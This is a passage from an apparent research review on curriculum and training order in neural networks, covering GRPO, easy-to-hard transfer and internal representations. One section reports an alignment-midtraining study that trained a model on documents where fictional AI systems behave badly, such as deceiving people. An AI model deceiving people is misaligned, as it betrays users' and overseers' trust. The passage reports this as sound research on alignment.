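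For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and a series built from its own checkpoints, the easy-first curriculum only matched ordinary sampling from the full dataset. It still beat the other orders of transitional problems, but only until test accuracy levelled off, so at least in that case the order mostly saved time. The chess runs lasted only 90 to 180 steps, which is too short to show whether the other orders would have caught up.

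Inamdar and colleagues also trained chess models of several strengths on puzzles from a single level, then tested them on puzzles one level above their own. Training on puzzles from that higher level almost always helped most. This supports choosing problems slightly beyond a model's ability, although training on the same level as the test would probably help anyway.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some correct answers

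In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program marks each of the model's attempts right or wrong. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt with the group's average. Each attempt receives an advantage

A = (r − r̄) / s

where r is its reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.6 and each wrong one about −0.5.

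If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no gradient, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The group of eight provides a gradient only if it contains both a success and a failure, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

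| Success rate, p | At least one success in eight | Both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | Almost 100% | 8% |

At p = 0.001, the model learns from only about one group in 125. If practice on easier problems raises p to 0.3, it learns from almost every group. A curriculum could therefore make a problem useful later in training even if it is practically useless at the start.

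For this to work, the training data must include easier problems that build the right skills. But Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for a small transformer that those problems can be anywhere in the shuffled data.

### Escaping zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a task that their starting model never solved. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could write out its reasoning before answering. It received a list of connections in a star-shaped network and had to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The hard version had ten branches of ten points each.

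Training only on the hard version left the success rate at zero. Three more elaborate methods, designed for tasks where correct answers are rare, also failed. Two of them reward intermediate steps that make a correct final answer more likely, but the measured increase is zero if no attempt ever reaches a correct answer.

Prakash and Buvanesh then made half of the training data easier by using networks with five branches of five points. With the same basic training method, the model learned the hard version too.

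Other easy problems did not help. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails on a network with ten. When the branches were only two points long, the model could look up the answer directly and did not learn to go back and try another branch. In both cases, it learned the easy half of the data and kept failing on the hard half.

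An equal, shuffled mixture of all four versions also worked, even though two of them were useless on their own. Developers therefore may not need to know in advance which problems are suitable, as long as the mixture includes some that are. A model trained only on the five-by-five networks also solved about 65% of the hard ones.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model, without worked solutions, to solve a task it never solved at the start. The essential change was to the data's content, not its order. Prakash and Buvanesh did not compare the mixture with an easy-first schedule, so a curriculum might have reached the same result sooner.

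### Fixed schedules at equal numbers of updates

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on artificial reasoning problems. Some problems described a chain of people, each with more or fewer objects than the last. Others required adding up many quantities, or working out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The researchers scored difficulty by the number of steps, quantities or characters, so the score didn't depend on wording or length.

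The study compared shuffled training with four schedules. Two went through the difficulty levels one at a time, either from easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest. The other two began with only the easiest or only the hardest level and gradually added the rest. Every run had the same number of weight updates. The tests included levels harder than any in the training data.

No schedule was consistently better than shuffling for either training method. The table gives some of the reinforcement-learning results on chain problems with eleven or more steps, for models trained on chains of one to five steps.

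| Model | Untrained | Shuffled | Easy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 69% | 75% | 76% |

The order of the training problems made almost no difference, even for models that training changed a lot. The models' answers were also very similar in length under every schedule, so order did not noticeably change how much reasoning they wrote out.

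The curriculum may have made no difference because the model could get the correct answers it needed from shuffled data. The smallest Llama model already solved 39% of five-step chains before training, so even the hardest training level would have given it useful groups from the start. On the adding-up problems, it initially solved only 4% of the hardest training level, so about 72% of groups of eight would at first contain no success. But the shuffled data also included easier levels, and after training on it the model reached 94% on the hardest level, the same as with the curriculum.

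Mordig and colleagues point out that they did not measure speed, and that a curriculum that adapts to the model might work better than a fixed one. They also trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, with clear levels of difficulty, whereas real collections of problems are less clearly graded.

### Choosing problems as the model improves

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested an adaptive schedule on 37,970 mathematics problems. The starting 1.7-billion-weight model got either all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on about half of them. Uniform sampling would therefore use about half of its attempts on problems that provide no gradient.

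The adaptive method sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the starting model got right. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how varied the rewards currently are and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. It then draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks a problem from the bin with the highest value. It mostly chooses bins where the model succeeds only some of the time, but the uncertainty about neglected bins grows, so it occasionally tries them again. As the model improves, the most useful bins can shift towards problems that were originally harder.

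Koyluoglu compared this adaptive method with uniform sampling in 168 runs. In each comparison, both methods had the same number of attempts, and each used the best learning rate found for it. The starting model solved 37.5% of the test problems. The best uniform setting reached 41.6%, and the best adaptive setting reached 42.9%. Uniform sampling stopped improving at a budget of 16,000 attempts, while the adaptive method kept improving up to the largest budget tested, 32,000.

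The gain of 1.3 points is modest, but careful tuning makes it more convincing than many larger gains. Only part of it comes from the order of the problems. When Koyluoglu chose the problems once, before training, the model got between half and two-thirds of the adaptive method's gain. That part comes from training on more suitable problems, and the rest depends on changing the selection as the model learns.

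The equal budgets also leave out the compute used to sort the problems into bins. Eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems comes to about 304,000, more than nine times the largest training budget. Developers could reuse these scores for many runs, but for a single run of this length, sorting would use far more compute than the adaptive method saves.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger reduction in training data from a curriculum that replaces questions with harder ones as the model masters them. With about 13,100 questions per epoch, the curriculum beat uniform sampling with 100,000 and matched two schedules that left out easier questions. With about 82,400 per epoch, closer to the baselines' budget, it beat all three. However, this larger version drew on a pool of 461,000 questions, so some of its advantage could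 come from wider coverage as well as from the timing.

### Problems the starting model could not solve

A model's average accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly indicates what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

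*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a curriculum on five open models. Relative to the starting models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

In each round of the curriculum, the model first attempts every problem up to 256 times. The results show which ones it solves easily, rarely or not at all. It then trains on a teacher model's worked solutions to ten problems it rarely solves and ten it has not solved. Finally, it trains with reinforcement learning on a range of difficulties chosen to include enough problems that it can sometimes solve. After three rounds, the hardest problems have usually become easier for the model to solve.

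The worked solutions contain information that the model could not have obtained from failed attempts, so the improvement can't be credited to order. A better control would train another model on the same teacher solutions, then use ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems in shuffled order.

Failing 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.001 has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the abilities that appear new could therefore have existed before training but rarely produced a correct answer. The results still show that Cai and colleagues' whole procedure let the model solve more problems in a practical number of attempts, while ordinary training did not.

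### Whether early effects survive later training

Reinforcement learning often comes near the end of a model's training, so it is a useful test of whether the effects of earlier material last.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy trained on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behave well. A second trained on the same number in which they behave badly, for example by deceiving people. The third skipped this stage. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

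On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the expected differences remained. The model trained on documents about good behaviour chose acceptable answers most often, followed by the model trained without this stage, then the model trained on documents about bad behaviour. The gaps were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were less like the documents.

In tests based on conversations, the two models trained on the documents mostly behaved alike, and both did as well as or better than the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the fictional systems behaved. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores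 did not differ significantly.

Early training therefore still had a measurable effect after reinforcement learning, but mainly on questions similar to the original material. The effect may have been weak in other situations because later training removed it, or because the documents never had much influence there.

The experiment varies the content of the early stage but not the order of the stages, so it doesn't measure path dependence itself. To test order, researchers would have to train every copy of the model on the same documents, before reinforcement learning for some copies and after it for others. They would also have to give every copy the same final stage of training, to rule out a recency effect.

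## Inspections of the network: does ordering unify its internal model?

Most of the experiments so far judged a network by its answers, which can be the same whether its internal model is unified or fragmented. To find out whether a curriculum unifies the internal model, researchers have to examine the network's parts or give it tests that a network with a fragmented model would fail.

Some researchers argue that the order of learning largely determines whether a network's internal model is unified. Their best-known evidence compares networks that differ in many ways besides the order of learning. More controlled experiments suggest that a network can develop a unified model without any ordering, and that a badly chosen order can prevent it from doing so.

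### Measuring unification

A unified internal model should have several properties, each of which researchers can test for.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| One shared circuit | Change a single weight and see whether related outputs change together |
| One geometry | Compare how networks trained on different tasks arrange the same things |
| Multi-step inference | Teach facts separately, then ask questions that combine them |
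| New facts that carry over | Teach a fact through one task, then test it on the others |

A common measure of shared geometry is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares the pattern of similarities between items in two networks, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same arrangement). Suppose each network represents a city by one number. Network A puts Lisbon at −1, Paris at 0 and Warsaw at 1. If network B puts them at −3, 0 and 3, its CKA with A is 1. If network C puts them at 0, −1 and 1, with Lisbon between the other two, its CKA with A is only 0.25. (With one number per city, the linear version of CKA is the squared correlation.)

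Researchers also use probes, simple predictors like those Dini and colleagues trained on their models' activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. A probe may find a city's longitude in a network whose later layers ignore it. To show that the network uses the longitude, a researcher has to alter that part of the activity and check that the output changes accordingly.

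### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main argument that ordering unifies a network's internal model comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures with no target picture. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly altering the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding neurons and connections.

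One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generates it into a standard layered network that produces exactly the same picture. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

Because the only input is a pixel's position, researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained many irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull did not match until the output layer.

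Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and independent concepts kept apart. They call the other network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, in which a concept is split into duplicate pieces that interfere with unrelated concepts.

Their weight-sweep test varies one weight over a range, keeps the others fixed and redraws the picture each time. A simpler example shows how this distinguishes a unified network from a fragmented one. Suppose a picture's brightness at horizontal position x is x². A unified network might compute wx² everywhere, with w = 1, while a fragmented one might compute ux² on the left and vx² on the right, with u = v = 1. Both draw the same picture, with a brightness of 4 at x = −2 and x = 2. Raising w to 1.5 changes both values to 6, so the picture stays symmetrical,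 but raising u to 1.5 changes only the left side and breaks the symmetry.

In the evolved skull network, sweeping one weight changed the height of the mouth and sweeping another made the skull wink, but the picture usually remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, the sweeps produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network's features would look tidier if they combined the neurons differently. They found similar disorder when they viewed the activity along its main directions of variation, and when they moved all the weights together in random directions.

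They attribute much of the difference to the order in which features appeared. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by a face-like pattern and only later by the skull. Each new picture inherited the network structure that produced symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished skull and learned its two sides separately.

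Kumar and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in language models, which learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has a general way to add, it may develop separate shortcuts for calculus. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have a unified procedure for adding, or separate procedures that cover more cases.

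Even so, they doubt that anyone could design an ideal order for all of a model's training data. They ask, for example, whether a model should learn about toasters before ovens. They also point out that people can reorganise existing knowledge, so a good order may not be the only way to produce a unified representation.

### What else differed between the skulls

The evolved and trained networks differed in more than the order in which they acquired features. The evolved network started small, grew, and changed by random mutation, while the trained one had all its layers from the start and changed by gradient descent. People also chose which of the evolved pictures survived, and people tend to like symmetry. They may have favoured networks whose offspring varied in interesting ways, which is close to what the weight sweep measures.

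The two networks also differed in that only the trained network had a target image. The skull was what the evolved network's mechanism happened to produce, and the trained network had to reproduce that exact picture, including its small irregularities.

The evolved network's history was also not a curriculum in the usual sense. Every ancestor drew a whole picture, so what changed over time was the goal, not the difficulty of the training examples. A closer test would train one network by gradient descent on a symmetrical blob, then a face, then the skull.

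Kumar and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley that used NEAT to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images, without human selection. The networks were much larger than the original Picbreeder networks, which suggests that neither evolution nor gradual growth is enough to produce a compact network. But removing the people also removed the intermediate pictures they had chosen, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of human taste.

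The pattern of connections also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved networks' specialised wiring, randomised the other weights and trained the networks on the finished pictures. With suitable settings, gradient descent produced partly organised features, many of them symmetrical. The result was fragile, and no network became as well organised as the evolved originals.

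Do and colleagues also tried to find good wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. They repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer, then retrained the network. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and clearer, more symmetrical features appeared. For each picture, the effect was strongest at a particular depth and weaker in shallower or deeper networks.

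The weight sweep can be scored by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Removing duplicate neurons gave a score above zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three. The score is imperfect, partly because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

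Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss function instead. The group includes two of Kumar's co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. They added an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Here its input was the first network's activity, and the first network was trained to minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

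where λ sets the strength of the added term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term pushes the first network towards them. To stop the autoencoder from simply adapting to irregular patterns, Sheppard and colleagues trained it only on the parts of the activity that it already rebuilt best.

Networks trained with this loss to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed more symmetrical features than an ordinary network, with no change in the order of the data. The results varied with the starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

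Sheppard and colleagues also measured the effect on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that wraps around after 97 numbers. An ordinary small transformer memorised its training problems within 1,000 steps but typically needed 98,000 to solve new ones. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The best version of the extra loss reduced the typical number of steps from 98,000 to 8,000. The ordinary network also learned to solve new problems eventually, so the measured benefit was speed. In some versions, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights helped, perhaps because any pressure towards simpler activity is useful in this task.

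These experiments show that gradient descent can produce more regular networks from unordered data. Learning symmetry early may still help, but the skulls alone aren't enough to tell how much.

### Showing the parts before the whole

A better-controlled case for order comes from Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, without any further change to their weights. The rule was a double exponential,

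y = b^(a^x) mod 59

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. The network saw x and y but had to infer a and b.

A smaller example uses 7 in place of 59, with a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2. The single exponentials are 3² = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 5² = 25, which leaves 4. The double exponential is 5⁹ = 1,953,125, which leaves 6. The network can't get 6 simply by reusing the answers 2 and 4. It has to work out a and b from the simpler examples, then combine them.

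In the curriculum condition, each prompt contained single exponentials with a, then single exponentials with b, then double exponentials with both (ten, ten and four examples in one version). The comparison network trained on prompts with 24 double exponentials and on separate prompts with single exponentials. Both networks trained on the same kinds of example with the same weight in the loss. The test used new pairs of a and b, although each number had appeared in other pairs during training.

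The curriculum-trained network often answered the first double exponential correctly, before its prompt had included an example of one. The comparison network could only guess the first answer because its prompt had not yet given any information about a or b. The stronger evidence is that the comparison network still made more errors after seeing many examples, even though Lee and colleagues had trained it for longer.

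In the curriculum-trained network, probes could decode b and the intermediate result needed for the double exponential, most clearly in layers 5 and 6 of eight. They were much less successful in the comparison network.

Lee and colleagues then gave the curriculum-trained networks single exponentials with one pair of numbers, followed by double exponentials with another pair. Networks that had trained with only four or eight double exponentials per prompt failed, and further examples did not help. Their answers therefore depended on the single exponentials earlier in the prompt, but not necessarily on the particular activity that the probes had read. Lee and colleagues describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational.

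The proportions mattered too. With four, four and 16 examples, the network learned to infer the double exponential directly from examples before it learned the single ones. Later it used the single exponentials to answer the first double question but relied more on direct inference for the rest. One network can therefore contain separate methods for combining the parts and for inferring the answer without them.

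This experiment ordered examples within each prompt, not over the course of training. The comparison also showed the parts and the whole separately, so it can't distinguish the effect of seeing the parts first from the effect of seeing everything together. A useful control would put the same 24 examples in one prompt in random order.

### Early organisation that outlasts later data

In *Scaffolded input promotes atomic organization in the recurrent neural network language model*, Huebner and Willits (2021) tested whether a clean start to training has lasting effects. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in an artificial language with four-word sentences. The second word always indicated the category of the fourth, and in some versions of the language the third word did too.

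If both words predict the fourth, a network can spread the information across them. Its representation of "dog", for example, might then contain only part of what it has learned about dogs, with the rest in the representations of words that often appear beside "dog". Huebner and Willits measured how well the representations of the second words alone sorted into the right categories, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

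Every network spent its last 1,500 steps on sentences in which the third word was fully redundant. Only the first 1,500 steps differed.

| Third word in the early sentences | Final score |
|---|---|
| Gave no information about the category | 0.88 |
| Gave the information half the time | 0.84 |
| Always gave the information | 0.78 |

Each score is an average over ten networks. After the cleanest start, the third words' representations never encoded the category, even though those words predicted the category perfectly in the second stage. Early training had a lasting effect on where the network stored its knowledge.

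However, the networks with a clean start also trained on different sentences, so order wasn't the only difference. Mixing the clean and redundant sentences throughout training would show whether the clean ones have to come first. The best score also fell from 1 to 0.88 during the second stage, and might have kept falling.

Huebner and Willits then used about 5 million words of speech addressed to children. Networks that started with perfectly sorted noun representations slowly lost that organisation over 3 million steps, but at the end their nouns were still much better sorted than those in ordinary networks. However, their first stage of training had supplied the correct categories, which ordinary text doesn't label.

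A fairer version of the experiment trained networks on the speech alone, then reset everything except the noun representations and continued training. Huebner and Willits describe a small improvement from the reset, but the averages in their text are slightly lower with it (65.7%) than without it (66.3%). In both experiments, the networks predicted new words about equally well with and without the special start, so the clearest effect of early training was on their internal organisation.

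### Orders that keep related facts apart

Training order can also determine whether a network connects two sets of facts. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns by analogy. If two things resemble each other and one has a property, the network should infer that the other has it too. The training data contain the resemblances and the properties, but not the conclusions.

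When the network learns the resemblances first, it represents similar things in almost the same direction, so a property it later learns for one also applies to the other. When it learns the properties first, the representations of similar things remain almost perpendicular, and the network does no better than chance on the analogies. The training loss doesn't show this difference, because it is low for both sets of facts in either order.

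This is a proven case of path dependence in a network's internal model. But the same theory shows that training on both sets together also aligns the representations, so a developer can get this alignment by shuffling the data, without knowing which facts should come first.

Simple-to-complex order doesn't always make representations more compact. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people and networks learned a rule with some exceptions. The networks' final representations had an average dimensionality (roughly, the number of directions they spread across) of 2.37 with the curriculum and 2.27 without it. The curriculum made no significant difference to how the networks separated items according to the rule, but it separated the exceptions more clearly, which can be useful even though it makes the representations slightly less compact.

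A strict curriculum can leave a network with no model that covers all its tasks. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes transformers learning modular arithmetic at four levels of difficulty. Networks trained on a mixture of the levels developed one structure shared by all four. Networks trained on the levels in turn got much worse at the easier ones. The paper attributes this to early solutions that trapped the network, but the last stage contained no easy problems, so forgetting may also have contributed. Ending the curriculum with a mixture of all four levels would show how much of the decline was permanent.

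### Starting with six colours

A small colour network shows how a narrow start to training can produce a disordered model. The network is an autoencoder trained to reproduce colours from their red, green and blue values. Added penalties were intended to arrange its compressed representation by hue, saturation and brightness, with the hues in a ring like a colour wheel.

They started with six colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Once these had settled, another penalty held them in place while training expanded to all hues, then to darker and paler colours. They expected the first stage to provide a simple framework for the rest, but about a quarter of the runs ended with a crumpled arrangement in which colours were out of order.

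The crumpling began in the first stage. Ignoring rotation and reflection, six colours can be arranged in a ring in 60 ways, and only one matches the colour wheel. A flexible network can reproduce six separate colours from any of these arrangements. Training on the hues in between favours placing neighbouring colours together much more strongly, but the network had already formed an arrangement before those hues were added.

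When the developers trained on every colour from the start, the network consistently formed a smooth sphere. They also replaced the staged penalties with ones that applied only to selected colours, so the improvement may not be due to the data alone. The penalty that held the first six colours in place probably made early mistakes harder to correct. In a separate comparison, introducing new colours gradually or in sudden steps led to almost the same final structure, so a smoother transition would probably not have solved the problem.

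### Many tasks over one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether task variety alone can unify a network's internal model. Transformers learned up to seven geometric tasks on a map of 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities, calculating an angle or deciding whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw only code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, never the coordinates.

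Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a curved sheet, and the compass-direction task separate clusters. Probes could recover the coordinates from most of these networks, but the networks' geometries differed along other directions in representation space, which a coordinate probe doesn't measure.

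Training on two or three tasks at once made the networks much more alike. Park found that the average CKA between networks with no tasks in common rose to about 0.85 in the middle layers. For a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the main directions of variation was enough to show a recognisable world map. The single-task networks, except the one trained on crossing lines, were also accurate on their own tasks, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

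No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but every network learned it when training included any other task. Park suggests that the other task first gives the network a usable map of the cities. This would be an implicit curriculum within mixed data, like the one Wang and colleagues found in their layered transformer.

Even with shared geometry, new facts learned through one task did not always carry over to the others. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task that included them. The training also included original data, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of the other tasks. Learning about Atlantis through angles improved the network's performance on the new cities across all seven tasks, but after learning about them through distances, it could use them only for distances.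 When the network was fine-tuned on several tasks together, adding certain tasks made it worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

The seven-task network's internal model was therefore only partly unified. It had a coherent map of the original cities, but adding a city through one task didn't always put that city on the map the other tasks used.

Park's comparison varies the set of tasks, not their order, so it shows that a shared geometry can form without ordering. Order could still matter, because the arrangement of the cities in these networks formed in roughly the first 15% of training and hardly changed afterwards. If a curriculum included only distances during that period, the network might keep its thread-like arrangement after the other tasks were added.

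### People who learned a map in rows

An experiment with 182 people tested more directly how learning order affects a mental map. They learned the positions of pictures on a hidden grid, which in some cases had edges that wrapped around. Training covered only single links between pictures, such as that the newspaper is to the right of the washing machine. Each person learned one map in groups of links from the same row or column, and another in groups of links scattered across the map. Both methods presented every link equally often.

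| Test | Grouped links | Scattered links |
|---|---|---|
| Single links, during training | 91% | 83% |
| Two-step routes | 56% | 64% |
| Two-step routes that turn a corner | 50% | 61% |
| Two-step routes in a straight line | 62% | 66% |
| Judging which picture is closer | 68% | 74% |

Grouping made the links easier to learn but harder to combine. The researchers suggest that people who learned by row and column stored the links as separate fragments. When the links are scattered, learning B to C may remind the learner of A to B from an earlier group, letting them join the two into A to C.

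This explanation is tentative. If grouping had produced intact rows and columns, people should have done well on straight routes, but they did slightly worse on those too. Leaving more time between row and column training did not increase the disadvantage. People may also have put in less effort because grouped training was easier, although a control experiment gave little support to one version of that idea. When participants could see all the pictures and arrange them on a grid, the two methods gave similar results. Grouping may still help when the aim is to keep two tasks separate in a network or a person's memory.

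Neither method put easy links first, so this wasn't a test of a curriculum by difficulty. It does suggest how order and variety could be connected, since the order of training determines how much of the map a learner sees in a short time. An easy-first schedule often narrows that range, as the six-colour stage did. Huebner and Willits's clean sentences removed a redundant clue but still covered every category, and the organisation they produced partly survived. A simple first stage may therefore help if it covers the whole structure in a cleaner form, and do harm if it covers only a small part of it.

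Researchers could test this with Park's cities. One group of networks would start with a few cities and all seven tasks, another with every city and one task, and a third with the full mixture. All three would then train on the full mixture for the same time. Any remaining difference in their geometry, or in how well they learned about Atlantis, would show how much the early stage mattered.

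## Tests on skills that were left out of training

Most curricula end on the full task, so the last stage trains the skill that the test measures. Researchers then can't tell from a good score whether the early stages taught the model anything general. To find out, they can train a model only on easy examples or component skills, then test it on the harder or combined skill.

### The hold-out design

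A hold-out test needs two copies of the model for comparison. One goes without the extra training, to show what the model could already do, and the other trains on the held-out skill, to show what direct training would have achieved. To measure the effect of order, researchers also need two models trained on the same easy material, one in order of difficulty and one in shuffled order. Most hold-out experiments don't include this second pair, so they measure the effect of which material the model trained on.

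A held-out skill can be more or less distant from the training data.

| Held-out skill | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A harder version of a trained skill | Train on three-digit sums, test on six-digit sums | Apply the same method for longer |
| A new combination of trained skills | Train on multiplication and unit conversion, test on a word problem that needs both | Recognise when to use each skill and pass results between them |
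| A new skill | Train on addition, test on map reading | Use something general that the two share |

Agents can struggle even with harder versions of a skill they were trained on. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on Minesweeper. Agents trained with either of two methods did worse as the number of boxes or mines increased.

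New questions of a kind the model has trained on are a much weaker test than questions that need a left-out skill. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight model started at 83.0% and reached 87.0% with the training questions and 88.0% with the test questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-weight model reached 74.0% either way. The test questions required almost nothing beyond what the training questions had taught.

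If a training task demonstrates the whole procedure needed for a held-out task, an agent can succeed by copying it. If the training and held-out tasks share no rules, failure shows only that the agent had nothing useful to learn from. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing business tasks, avoids both problems by spreading simple rules over five training tasks and recombining them in five test tasks.

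Results from pretrained language models are harder to interpret, because the pretraining text probably included examples of the held-out skill. Fine-tuning on easy data might then only bring out an ability the model already had. Training a model from scratch or using invented skills makes the test stricter.

The results also matter for selective competence, because if models routinely learned hard skills from easy data, leaving out the hard data would not prevent them from learning those skills.

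### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well easy data can replace hard data. They calculated

share of the gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard test questions, after training on easy data, on hard data or on nothing. If an untrained model scores 40%, a model trained on hard questions 60% and a model trained on easy ones 56%, easy training recovers 16 of the 20 points, or 80%.

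The main experiments tested Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, on school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge puzzles, and GSM8K. The model either received eight to ten worked examples in the prompt or had a small set of weights trained on 160 examples. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, although it recovered less on GSM8K when weights were trained.

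The share of the gap recovered fell when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third-grade science.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the easy examples bring out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. They don't claim to have taught it new skills, and ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. The researchers also could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the pretraining text. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether training on easy examples can teach a hard skill.

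Transfer was weaker in other experiments. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned on easy problems, hard problems or both. Accuracy fell when the model was trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse. Training on both gave the best accuracy on the full test set.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer scale of difficulty. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

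chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives a difficulty for every question.

Researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap grew, and eventually some models did worse than before fine-tuning. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the main model worse at easy ones.

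These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who measured how much of the gain from hard training easy training could recover. Kordi and colleagues instead report the gain over the untrained model. The share recovered is undefined if neither easy nor hard training helps, and if hard training adds only two points, an error of one point changes the share by half. On the school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group, so easy data had little to recover.

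The two groups also disagree about which questions are hard. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and question length, mostly had little relation to how hard questions were for models. An "easy" set chosen by grade level may therefore include many questions that are hard for a model, which would make easy-to-hard transfer look better than it is.

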